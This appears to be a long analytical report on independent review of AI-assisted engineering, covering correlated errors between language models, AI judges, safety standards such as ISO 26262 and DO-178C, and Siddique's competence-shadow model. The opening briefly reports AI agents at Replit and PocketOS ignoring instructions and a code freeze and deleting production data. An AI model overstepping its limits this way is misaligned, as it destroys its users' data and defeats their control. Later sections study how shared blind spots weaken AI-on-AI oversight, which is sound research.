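In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, people relied on an agent to obey their instructions. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and an agent, unlike an engineer, has no career to lose if it breaks a code freeze. Both hosting companies responded with technical barriers, which the usual ranking of controls places above instructions.

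However, the barriers were missing because of organisational failures. Somebody at PocketOS could have asked what the token could delete and whether a recent backup existed elsewhere. At Replit, a reviewer from outside the development team might have questioned the shared database before Lemkin lost his records.

Amazon's Kiro team has since described a more cautious division of labour, although Amazon has not linked it to the December event. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an agent investigates alarms on the live system and an engineer decides what to do. About 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest. In one case the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes.

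### Outages that AI did not cause

Since these incidents, people have tended to suspect AI whenever a large service fails. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, warns against this, citing the AWS outage of October 2025. AWS traced the outage to a race condition in its ordinary automation, a fault that appears only when processes run in a certain order. The fault erased the internet address of a major database service. AWS did not mention AI-written code in its published explanation.

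A run of failures in November 2026 also raised suspicions that AI was involved. Microsoft's email service was down for most of a day, but the company said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. According to Microsoft, its engineers had shipped a faulty fix in July, and the bug went unnoticed for over three months until a certain kind of load triggered it. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts this explanation but still uses the outages to warn about unreviewed AI code. The warning may be sound, but an outage that didn't involve AI is poor evidence for it. The outage does show that a fault can pass a company's existing checks and cause no trouble for months, so a week without problems after a release is weak evidence that the change is safe.

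### Surveys that blame AI

Surveys may indicate how common these incidents are, which single cases can't. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey by Undo, which sells debugging software. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said they had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Undo also found that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code, a result in which it has a commercial interest.

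Even if every answer was honest, the 81% says little about how often AI-assisted changes fail. Suppose each company merges 1,000 such changes a month, or 6,000 in six months, and each change independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident. The share of companies with at least one incident is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^6000

This equals 81% when *p* is about 1 in 3,600. If each company merges only 100 changes a month, the same 81% implies a failure rate of about 1 in 360, ten times higher. Large companies also have incidents with hand-written code, for which Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure. "Linked to" is also vague, and would include the incident involving Amazon's outdated wiki, in which no AI system wrote any code.

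The same caution applies to CodeRabbit's argument that AI-generated code and immature processes make failures more likely, because CodeRabbit sells automated code review and profits if customers believe this. The argument could still be correct. The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, which is worth following up.

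### No failure rates before and after

Amazon, Replit and Railway described their new safeguards but gave no failure rates from before or after introducing them. Amazon's 90-day reset should have ended around June 2026, but the company does not appear to have published the results.

This hardly matters for some technical fixes. Railway says nobody can now delete a volume instantly, and a customer can check by deleting a test volume and trying to get it back. Peer review is harder to check, because its value depends on how often reviewers notice a dangerous request, and a customer can't learn that from one trial.

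A collection of incidents can't show how well a control works, because the public hears about a control mainly when it fails. If a reviewer at AWS turns down a dangerous request, no journalist writes about it. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 99 out of 100 dangerous changes, while another company has no reviewers and makes a single dangerous change. Both end up with one outage and one bad headline. Telling the companies apart would require knowing how many dangerous changes people and agents attempted, including those that reviewers stopped.

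Comparing incident counts before and after the reset could also overstate its effect, because Amazon acted straight after an exceptionally bad week. If its shop normally had one severe incident a week on average, and the incidents were independent, about 2% of weeks would have four or more by chance, or roughly one week a year. The following week would still have one incident on average, whether or not anybody changed the rules, so a useless rule could easily look effective. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Treadwell's note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025.

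Amazon could have avoided this problem by starting the reset on a random half of the 335 systems and on the rest a few weeks later. Comparing incidents per 1,000 changes in the two halves would have given some idea of what the extra reviewers achieved. But with millions of orders at stake, managers may not have wanted to delay the reset on half of the systems.

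## When does a second check add protection, and what makes it independent?

After its outages in March 2026, Amazon told engineers to have two people review changes to the most important parts of its online store. The protection a second reviewer adds depends on which faults the first one misses.

Two reviewers who each miss one fault in ten would both miss only one in 100, by the simple multiplication used for the Swiss cheese model. This assumes that they miss faults independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same fault. Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, partly because some faults are hard for everybody to find.

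### Easy faults and hard faults

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for separately written versions of the same program. On any given input, some proportion θ of programmers would write a version that fails. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

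P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same reasoning to people and methods that look for faults in a single program. Here θ is the difficulty of a fault, meaning the probability that a certain kind of checker misses it. The variance of θ is zero only if every fault is equally difficult. Otherwise, more faults will get past two checkers of the same kind than multiplying their individual probabilities of a miss predicts, even if the checkers work separately.

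Suppose nine faults in ten are easy and the rest are hard, and that a checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones.

| Checkers | Easy faults that all of them miss | Hard faults that all of them miss | Share of all faults missed | Share if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 1% | 81% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Three | 0.1% | 73% | 7.4% | 0.6% |

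Each checker misses 18% of faults overall, so if their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 3.2% (18% of 18%). The variance of difficulty adds another 5.8 percentage points, so they actually both miss 9%. The second checker therefore halves the number of missed faults, whereas a manager who multiplied the two rates would expect a cut of more than four-fifths. A third checker hardly helps, because nine-tenths of the faults that two checkers both miss are hard ones. A company that keeps adding similar reviewers is therefore mostly paying them to find faults that one reviewer would have caught.

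### A weaker checker can be a better partner

For two different kinds of checker, Littlewood and colleagues replace the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the same faults are difficult for both. The covariance can be negative if one checker is good at finding the faults the other misses, and the pair then does better than independence would predict.

In the infusion pump example, suppose an engineer with the miss rates in the table and a neonatal nurse who cannot read the code both check the pump. The nurse misses 40% of the faults that the engineer finds easy, but only 20% of those the engineer finds hard, such as an alarm limit that doesn't suit premature babies. Alone, the nurse misses 38% of all faults, about twice as many as a second engineer would. Yet only 5.4% of faults get past both the engineer and the nurse, compared with 9% for two engineers. Multiplying the engineer's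 and nurse's overall miss rates would have predicted 6.8%.

These rates are made up, and a real manufacturer would have to measure its own. Littlewood and colleagues think such measurements are more practical for methods of finding faults than for separately written programs, and they try the idea on data from a railway signalling application. They warn that some faults cause failures far more often than others, so a method that finds many faults that rarely cause failures may do little for safety.

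### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program uses radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

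Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes in geometry. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer on paper but not always after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. Drawing the students from two universities did not help much either, since the shared faults they had examined all turned up at both.

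The experiment refuted an assumption that some engineers had used to argue for testing each version less thoroughly, but a second version still added protection. The published tables imply that an average version failed 702 times in the million tests and an average pair failed together about 13 times. A second version therefore made undetected failures at least 54 times rarer, although they would have been about 1,900 times rarer if the versions had failed independently.

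Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs they tested had at most 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method objected more strongly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that separate versions make a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

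### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Few companies could afford to write a program three times. AI agents make this cheap, so researchers are studying it again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 different models and asked each to implement it in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those had no failures in a million further tests.

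The others often failed together. Two or more versions failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' agents.

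Ron and colleagues still found voting worthwhile, because having three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. But a single bad program accounted for more than half of the failures by individual versions, and almost any two other versions would outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because voting doesn't help when two of the three versions are wrong. The problem is also much discussed and may have been in the models' training data, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to new specifications.

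*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a broader set of tasks, 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made hardly any difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, where an engineer would most want a second opinion.

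Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

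The 60% is the share of joint errors on which two models agree, not the share of questions that both get wrong. If both were wrong on 5% of questions, they would give the same wrong answer on 3%. On the other 2%, their answers would differ, and the disagreement would alert somebody. Newer models have replaced most of those in the 2025 studies and make fewer mistakes, but they can still share the mistakes they do make.

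### When one model checks another

AI code reviewers put these findings to a practical test, since one model often reviews what another has written. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple form of this, in which two models judge the same list of claims. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

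P(both accept a false claim) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the familiar multiplication, and the second is the cost of shared blind spots. The checkers in the table above, with their easy and hard faults, have a correlation of 0.39. By coincidence, this is also the average correlation between the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). A standard formula converts a panel of *n* equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

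*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The nine judges are equivalent to an estimated 2.2 independent judges, and adding more of the same kind would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

A checking model from a different company may add little more protection than one from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer should therefore care more about the checker's accuracy than about who made it, and should ideally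 test the pair on known faults.

Voting has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

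AI judges can also be biased towards models like themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Companies can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must have made a mistake together. The method misses errors in which both models consistently prefer the false statement, and most of a well-trained model's errors are of that kind.

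A human checker may share fewer errors with a model than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figure comes from earlier research, and forecasting is very different from reviewing code.

An AI reviewer that reads the same request as the agent would probably accept the same pump limit of 600 mmHg for every patient. A technician who runs the pump at 1 millilitre an hour, blocks the tube and times the alarm measures how the pump behaves, so misreading the request cannot affect the result. The technician still has to know that low flow rates matter.

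### A check that the developer controls

The car-parts supplier AUMOVIO has tried separating the checker from the generator. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant with three tools, which generate, edit and verify code. Most coding agents decide when to check their work, but here developers can also run the verification tool themselves on any code, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check".

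Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. When they were surveyed on which of its three tools they used most, verification got four votes and the other two got three each. Some developers also ran the verification tool on human-written code. The survey suggests that engineers will use such a tool, but a lead of one vote means little, and Zinovyeva and colleagues did not measure whether the tool reduced faults. Most of these researchers work for Amazon Web Services, whose cloud runs the assistant.

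The separation was also incomplete, because the generator received the same rules that the automatic checks used for scoring. On C code, the best model broke 1.22 coding rules per function, while AUMOVIO's engineers had broken 2.45 in code already running in cars. Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the AI wrote better code. The checks searched for recognisable patterns, such as a guard against missing data, and the AI put guards everywhere. Engineers often leave a guard out because they know another part of the program has already made the check. A generator can therefore score well without making the code safer, and a hazard the rules don't cover will get past both the generator and the checker.

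### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The standard IEEE 1012, which covers verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a report on the space shuttle's software, explains what each requires:

- Technical independence: the checkers did not help to develop the product, and they form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any that they share with the developers.
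- Managerial independence: the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide what to examine, how and when. Ideally they report to the developers and to senior management at the same time.
- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot cut it when the findings are unwelcome.

Technical independence reduces shared blind spots, while managerial and financial independence make it more likely that someone acts on a fault a checker finds. When Columbia was lost, NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and technical skill could not have made up for that.

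AI tools mainly threaten technical independence. Two departments may have separate managers and budgets, but if both use the same model to interpret a requirement, it can lead them to the same mistake. By the National Academies' reasoning, they should either use different tools or test the shared one thoroughly.

The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. A team inside the development group hears about problems at once but may go along with the group's mistakes. The US Navy prioritized separation for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and another check it. When an AI agent can change a program several times a day, a distant team cannot look at every change, so its time is probably better spent on the hazard analysis and the tests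 that every change must pass.

### More independence for greater danger

Safety standards ask for more independence as the possible harm grows. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, defines four levels for its most important reviews:

| Level | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is recommended; if it takes place, someone other than the author must do it |
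| I1 | The review is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The level depends on how dangerous a failure would be, rated from A to D. For the final safety assessment, the standard sets no requirement at A, I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every rating. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the rating, so a mistake there would weaken every later check. The pump's manufacturer made its mistake in its hazard analysis.

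DO-178C applies the same principle to airliner software. At level D, where a failure would be a minor problem, someone other than the author must check 2 of the 26 objectives. This rises to 5 of 62 at level C, 18 of 69 at level B, and 30 of 71 at level A, the most critical.

DO-178C and ISO 26262 both define independence by who does the work, and ISO 26262 also considers whom they report to. Neither requires measuring whether the author and checker miss the same faults. DO-178C allows a tool to replace the second person. That is sensible for a conventional tool that engineers have tested for the purpose, but an AI reviewer built on the same model as the author could meet the definition and still repeat the author's mistake.

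### Does NASA's outside checking work?

NASA has had a dedicated programme for independent verification and validation since the 1990s. *SWE-141*, a page of its software handbook, requires outside checks for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for certain smaller projects with valuable payloads. The checkers must be technically, managerially and financially independent, and cannot work for a company associated with the developer.

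Evidence that independent validation reduces failures is weak. NASA's handbook attributes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 largely to software problems and a lack of thorough independent validation, but we can't tell from one loss how many other spacecraft such checks have saved. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that its outside teams had found errors that everyone else would have overlooked, and that their presence made developers more careful. Both claims are plausible, but they come from an organisation that had chosen to pay for the checks.

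An older trial of outside verification was less favourable. In the early 1980s, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried it on flight-dynamics software and compared the results with those of earlier projects. *Evaluation of an Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Methodology for Flight Dynamics* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1985) concluded that it was not cost-effective for such software. A comparison with past projects is also weak evidence, and flight-dynamics software on the ground is less dangerous than the software NASA now sends to outside checkers.

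NASA checks its largest and riskiest projects, so comparing its current checked and unchecked projects would be misleading. A fairer comparison is possible because some projects qualify for outside checks but get none from the central programme when money is short. Under NASA's rules, these projects must either pay for the checks themselves or obtain a waiver. Researchers could compare serious software faults in the projects with waivers and in similar projects with checks, although there may be too few of either to give a clear answer.

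### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have better data because nurses give thousands of doses a week and observers can watch them. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

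Only three of the studies described whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, for instance by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, distinguished independent double-checks from primed ones in a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses carried one out for 93.5%. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Nearly all the other double-checks were primed.

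The required checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. The 36 independently double-checked doses are far too few to judge whether independent double-checking works. The study mainly shows that a hospital can record excellent compliance with a check that hardly anyone performs as intended.

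When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. A nurse who has doubts about a dose may check it more carefully than one who is following a rule. But nurses may also have chosen to check when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

Pull requests also tend to prime the second reviewer, who has usually seen the agent's confident summary, the passing tests and a colleague's approval before reading the code.

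## Who should validate AI-assisted work, and should they see the AI's answer first?

A company can make a second check less dependent on the first by using reviewers with different knowledge, or by asking reviewers to think about the problem before they see the AI's answer. Experiments on the first approach give mixed but mildly encouraging results. The second is sensible and easy to try, but the figures that apply most directly to engineering come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs.

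### What each party can see

Six parties could usefully check the new alarm limit on the infusion pump:

| Party | Sees well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Author (the engineer responsible for the agent's work) | What the request meant, and which options the team rejected | A mistake in their own reading of the request |
| Peer engineer | Side effects in nearby code, and how similar changes have failed | Whether the request made sense in the first place |
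| Safety or security specialist | Combinations of failures, and ways to misuse the pump on purpose | How a ward works at three in the morning |
| Operator (the hospital's equipment department) | Old tubing, mixed models of pump, missed updates | What one nurse does for one patient |
| User (the nurse) | Which patients get which flow rates, and which alarms staff ignore | What the software can and can't do |
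| Outside assessor | Assumptions that everyone in the company shares | Details that take months to learn |

An AI agent weakens the first row. Engineers who write code by hand usually remember where they had to guess. When an agent writes the code, the engineer may not know that the request left anything to guess, so they can't warn the reviewers.

Technical teams tend to leave out the people who know the setting. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects on AI and autonomous machines, in fields from ambulance response to fruit picking, and counted only one that used a method for understanding the wider work setting. Researchers on that project observed and interviewed staff at the Welsh ambulance service to learn how an AI tool would fit in with their tasks, equipment and organisation. The count uses a strict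 definition, since the paper's table describes another project, on managing medicines, as focused on the clinical system and not the technology. These projects put AI into products, whereas the pump's manufacturer only used it to write software, but a team can overlook the ward in either case.

It also matters when these people join. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued for sharing decisions with affected communities from the start, instead of asking for their views after the main decisions. Dillahunt thought this made developers much more likely to foresee harms. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the pump example, where a nurse could change one number at the request stage but would have to stop the release once it was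 finished.

### Do reviewers in different roles find more faults?

Perspective-based reading is the most direct test of whether varied viewpoints help. Each inspector reads a document as someone who will have to work from it, usually a designer, a tester or a user, and makes something from it, such as a rough design, a set of tests or a user's manual. The tester, for instance, writes tests for every requirement and checks whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. Someone who has to use a requirement should notice gaps that a passive reader would miss.

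Basili, Green and colleagues tried this in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* with professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in 1994 and 14 in 1995. Each developer first looked for faults in two documents using their usual method, then learned one of the three roles and inspected two others. Two of the four documents described everyday systems, a bank machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's work on flight dynamics. The researchers had planted faults in all four.

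The developers worked alone. Basili and colleagues formed teams afterwards on paper by pooling the faults that three people had found, and averaged the results over all possible teams:

| Run and documents | Faults found, usual method | Faults found, three roles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
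| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the roles made no difference. To calculate it, the researchers reshuffled the developers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way. For the everyday systems in 1995, one of the 3,003 groupings gave a larger gap than the actual grouping. The researchers treated the 1994 run as a pilot because the NASA documents were too long and people had worked at their desks with phone calls coming in.

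The 1995 result is encouraging, but the variety of roles may not explain it. Individuals also improved on the everyday systems, from 24.6% of the faults to 32.1%. Three people working independently would together find about 57% of the faults at the lower rate and about 69% at the higher one. So roughly 12 of the 14 percentage points that the teams gained could have come from each person reading better, rather than from their looking in different places. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone used the usual method first and no control group used it again on the second day.

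*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a Shape of Code blog post with the same title as the original paper, reanalysed the paper's data with a statistical model that allows for repeated measurements of the same person. In this analysis, the roles made no noticeable difference to how many faults individuals found, whereas the kind of document and whether they read it first or second that day both mattered. The reanalysis did not look at teams, so it casts doubt on the gain for individuals more than on the main result.

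*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested the method's assumption that reviewers in different roles find different faults. Thirty students at Lund University reviewed the same two everyday documents, ten as designers, ten as testers and ten as users. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. A simulation suggested that 30 students were enough to detect fairly small differences. If all three roles find the same faults, a team with one of each has no advantage over a team of three testers.

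Other replications are just as uneven. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) compared roles with a checklist in two Brazilian classes of 18 students. Neither class showed a significant gain for teams (p = 0.33 and 0.14). In the first class, the students with roles found 14 of the 32 faults in the parking-garage document between them, and those with checklists found 20. In the second class, the students with roles found 20 and those with checklists found 14.

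*What do we know about perspective based reading* (2009) pooled the available experiments. Teams with roles did better than teams that read without guidance, but worse than teams with checklists. The paper also found strong signs of researcher bias, which is a reason to discount the more favourable studies.

On balance, these experiments support giving reviewers a specific job rather than letting them read as they please. They give much weaker support to the idea that similar people find different faults when they play different roles. An engineer who reads as a user still has an engineer's knowledge, and checking the pump required someone who knew how slowly a premature baby receives a drug. Basili and colleagues assigned roles at random in 1995 and expected a larger gain from people in roles they already knew, although years of experience in a role made no clear difference in their data.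 The planted faults were also limited to ones that software researchers had thought of, so they could not include a missed need that only a nurse would know about. The experiments therefore probably understate what a real outsider adds.

For the same reason, telling an AI model to review work as if it were a nurse is a poor substitute for review by a nurse, especially since changing the prompt did so little to vary a model's mistakes on the programming-contest problems.

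### The cost of extra checkers

Every added party can delay a change. If each of the six replied within two days 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would reply in time for only 26% of changes (0.8⁶), even working in parallel. An agent can produce several changes while the team waits for one answer, and the team will be more tempted to skip the slowest party as the queue grows.

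Adding reviewers can also reduce the share of faults caught. Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80% of faults, but two reviewers are each less careful and catch only 50%. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 75%. Preston and colleagues warn of a related problem after release, when hazards go unnoticed because nobody is clearly responsible for watching an AI system. Naming one person who must decide, and recording what each of the others examined, takes little effort and helps guard against both problems.

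An approval adds nothing when the person giving it cannot judge the work. If the manufacturer asks a neonatal nurse to approve a pull request, the nurse can only trust the engineers, but the approval will later look like evidence that somebody from the ward had checked the software. The nurse could usefully say whether a 36-minute delay before the alarm would be acceptable for a baby on 1 millilitre an hour. A checker needs a question within their competence, and a "no" that the release manager cannot simply overrule. Checking also takes the nurse's time away from the ward, and the manufacturer ought to pay for that time.

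No company can have all six parties validate every change. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the depth of validation by how much the AI does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do. It describes four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: the model only improves what an engineer has written, makes suggestions that an engineer must approve, carries out a task while people supervise, or acts without human oversight. Combining these with low, medium or high impact gives four levels of risk. A meeting summary needs only a quick check for plausibility, while an autonomous model that affects control logic needs extensive validation and a fallback.

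The pump's new limit would rank high on this scale because the agent wrote safety-relevant code largely by itself. But somebody has to classify the change, and a product manager may see raising one number as a minor settings change. The classification therefore also needs an independent check, as the hazard analysis does under ISO 26262.

### Siddique's model of a narrowed search

If the right people are available, they could start by correcting the AI's list of hazards or by writing their own. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a mathematical argument for writing their own first.

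Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five kinds. Domain knowledge covers how the pump and its tubing work, and standards expertise covers what the rules require. Operational experience is knowing how pumps have failed in practice. Contextual understanding is recognising that a late alarm can be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another. Judgement is a sense of how likely and serious a hazard is, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened. Few engineers have all five. Siddique considers AI models strong on standards and paperwork but weak on the last three kinds, because these depend on long-term feedback from the real world. Siddique leaves open whether AI could acquire them.

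The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's search after reading an AI's analysis. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value:

- Scope framing: the AI's categories shape what counts as a hazard, so the engineer can readily think of only 80% of the possibilities.
- Attention: checking the AI's entries takes up 70% of the engineer's effort, which leaves 30% for finding what is missing.
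- Confidence: engineers doubt a hazard that the AI did not list, and keep only 70% of those they find.
- Time: managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the hours for analysis by 40%, which leaves 60%.

The first three factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the time cut lowers the product to about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of all issues alone then finds less than 9% of the issues the AI missed.

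Siddique compares four ways of working. Let *h* be the share of issues a human finds alone (0.85), *a* the share the AI finds (0.65), and *k* the number of human analysts.

When humans review the AI's draft, the result contains everything the AI found plus whatever the reviewers add. With *s* for the 0.168 and *t* for the time factor of 0.6, the expected share is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *s* × *t* × *h*)^*k*]

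One reviewer gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%.

When humans and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges their lists, an issue escapes only if everyone misses it. Siddique allows for shared blind spots with a correlation *ρ* of 0.3 and a probability *b* of 0.4 that everyone misses a shared issue:

1 − *ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)^*k* (1 − *a*)

Three analysts and the AI give 88%.

When the AI does only clerical work, such as formatting and cross-references, the human's 85% falls slightly because some of that work affects the analysis. Siddique assumes this happens 3% of the time and affects half the issues, which gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or 84%.

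Finally, the human can go first and then ask the AI what is missing. Siddique assumes that the human accepts 70% of the AI's valid additions (*c*), and that seeing the human's list reduces the AI's own search by 30% (*r*):

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *a*

This gives 90%, the best of the four.

### Testing the numbers

Siddique acknowledges that the parameters are illustrative and were not measured in safety engineering. The comparison has other problems that better measurements would not fix.

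The 88% for separate analyses applies to three human analysts, while the 68% for reviewing applies to one reviewer. With three people in both cases, the figure for reviewing would rise to about 73%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to about 15. With one person in both cases, the figure for separate analysis would fall to about 84%, leaving a gap of about 16 points.

The treatment of time is also uneven. The text says that time pressure applies when the human goes first, and also to separate analyses, where Siddique suggests a milder factor of 0.85. Neither formula includes it. The summary table even counts one active mechanism for the human-first arrangement where the text names two. Here are all the arrangements with one analyst and the same time factor in each column, applied to *h* as Siddique does for reviewing:

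| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | Full time | 85% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 85% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| Human reviews the AI's draft | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Separate analyses | 88% (three analysts) | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| AI does clerical work | 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Human goes first | 90% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

Analysing the problem before seeing the AI's draft is no longer the best option once the analyst has slightly less time. In the last column, reviewing a draft is marginally better than going first and far better than working alone. Siddique's claim that AI assistance lowers quality rests on comparing a hurried engineer who has AI with an unhurried one who does not. That comparison is fair if the AI causes the hurry, as Siddique believes, but if the schedule was already short, the draft improves quality.

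The model may overstate the effect of lost time, because it assumes that 15% less time means 15% fewer findings. Analysts probably find the obvious issues early. If they find a constant fraction of the remaining issues each hour, 15% less time lowers the share they find from 85% to only 80%, and going first still gives 86%.

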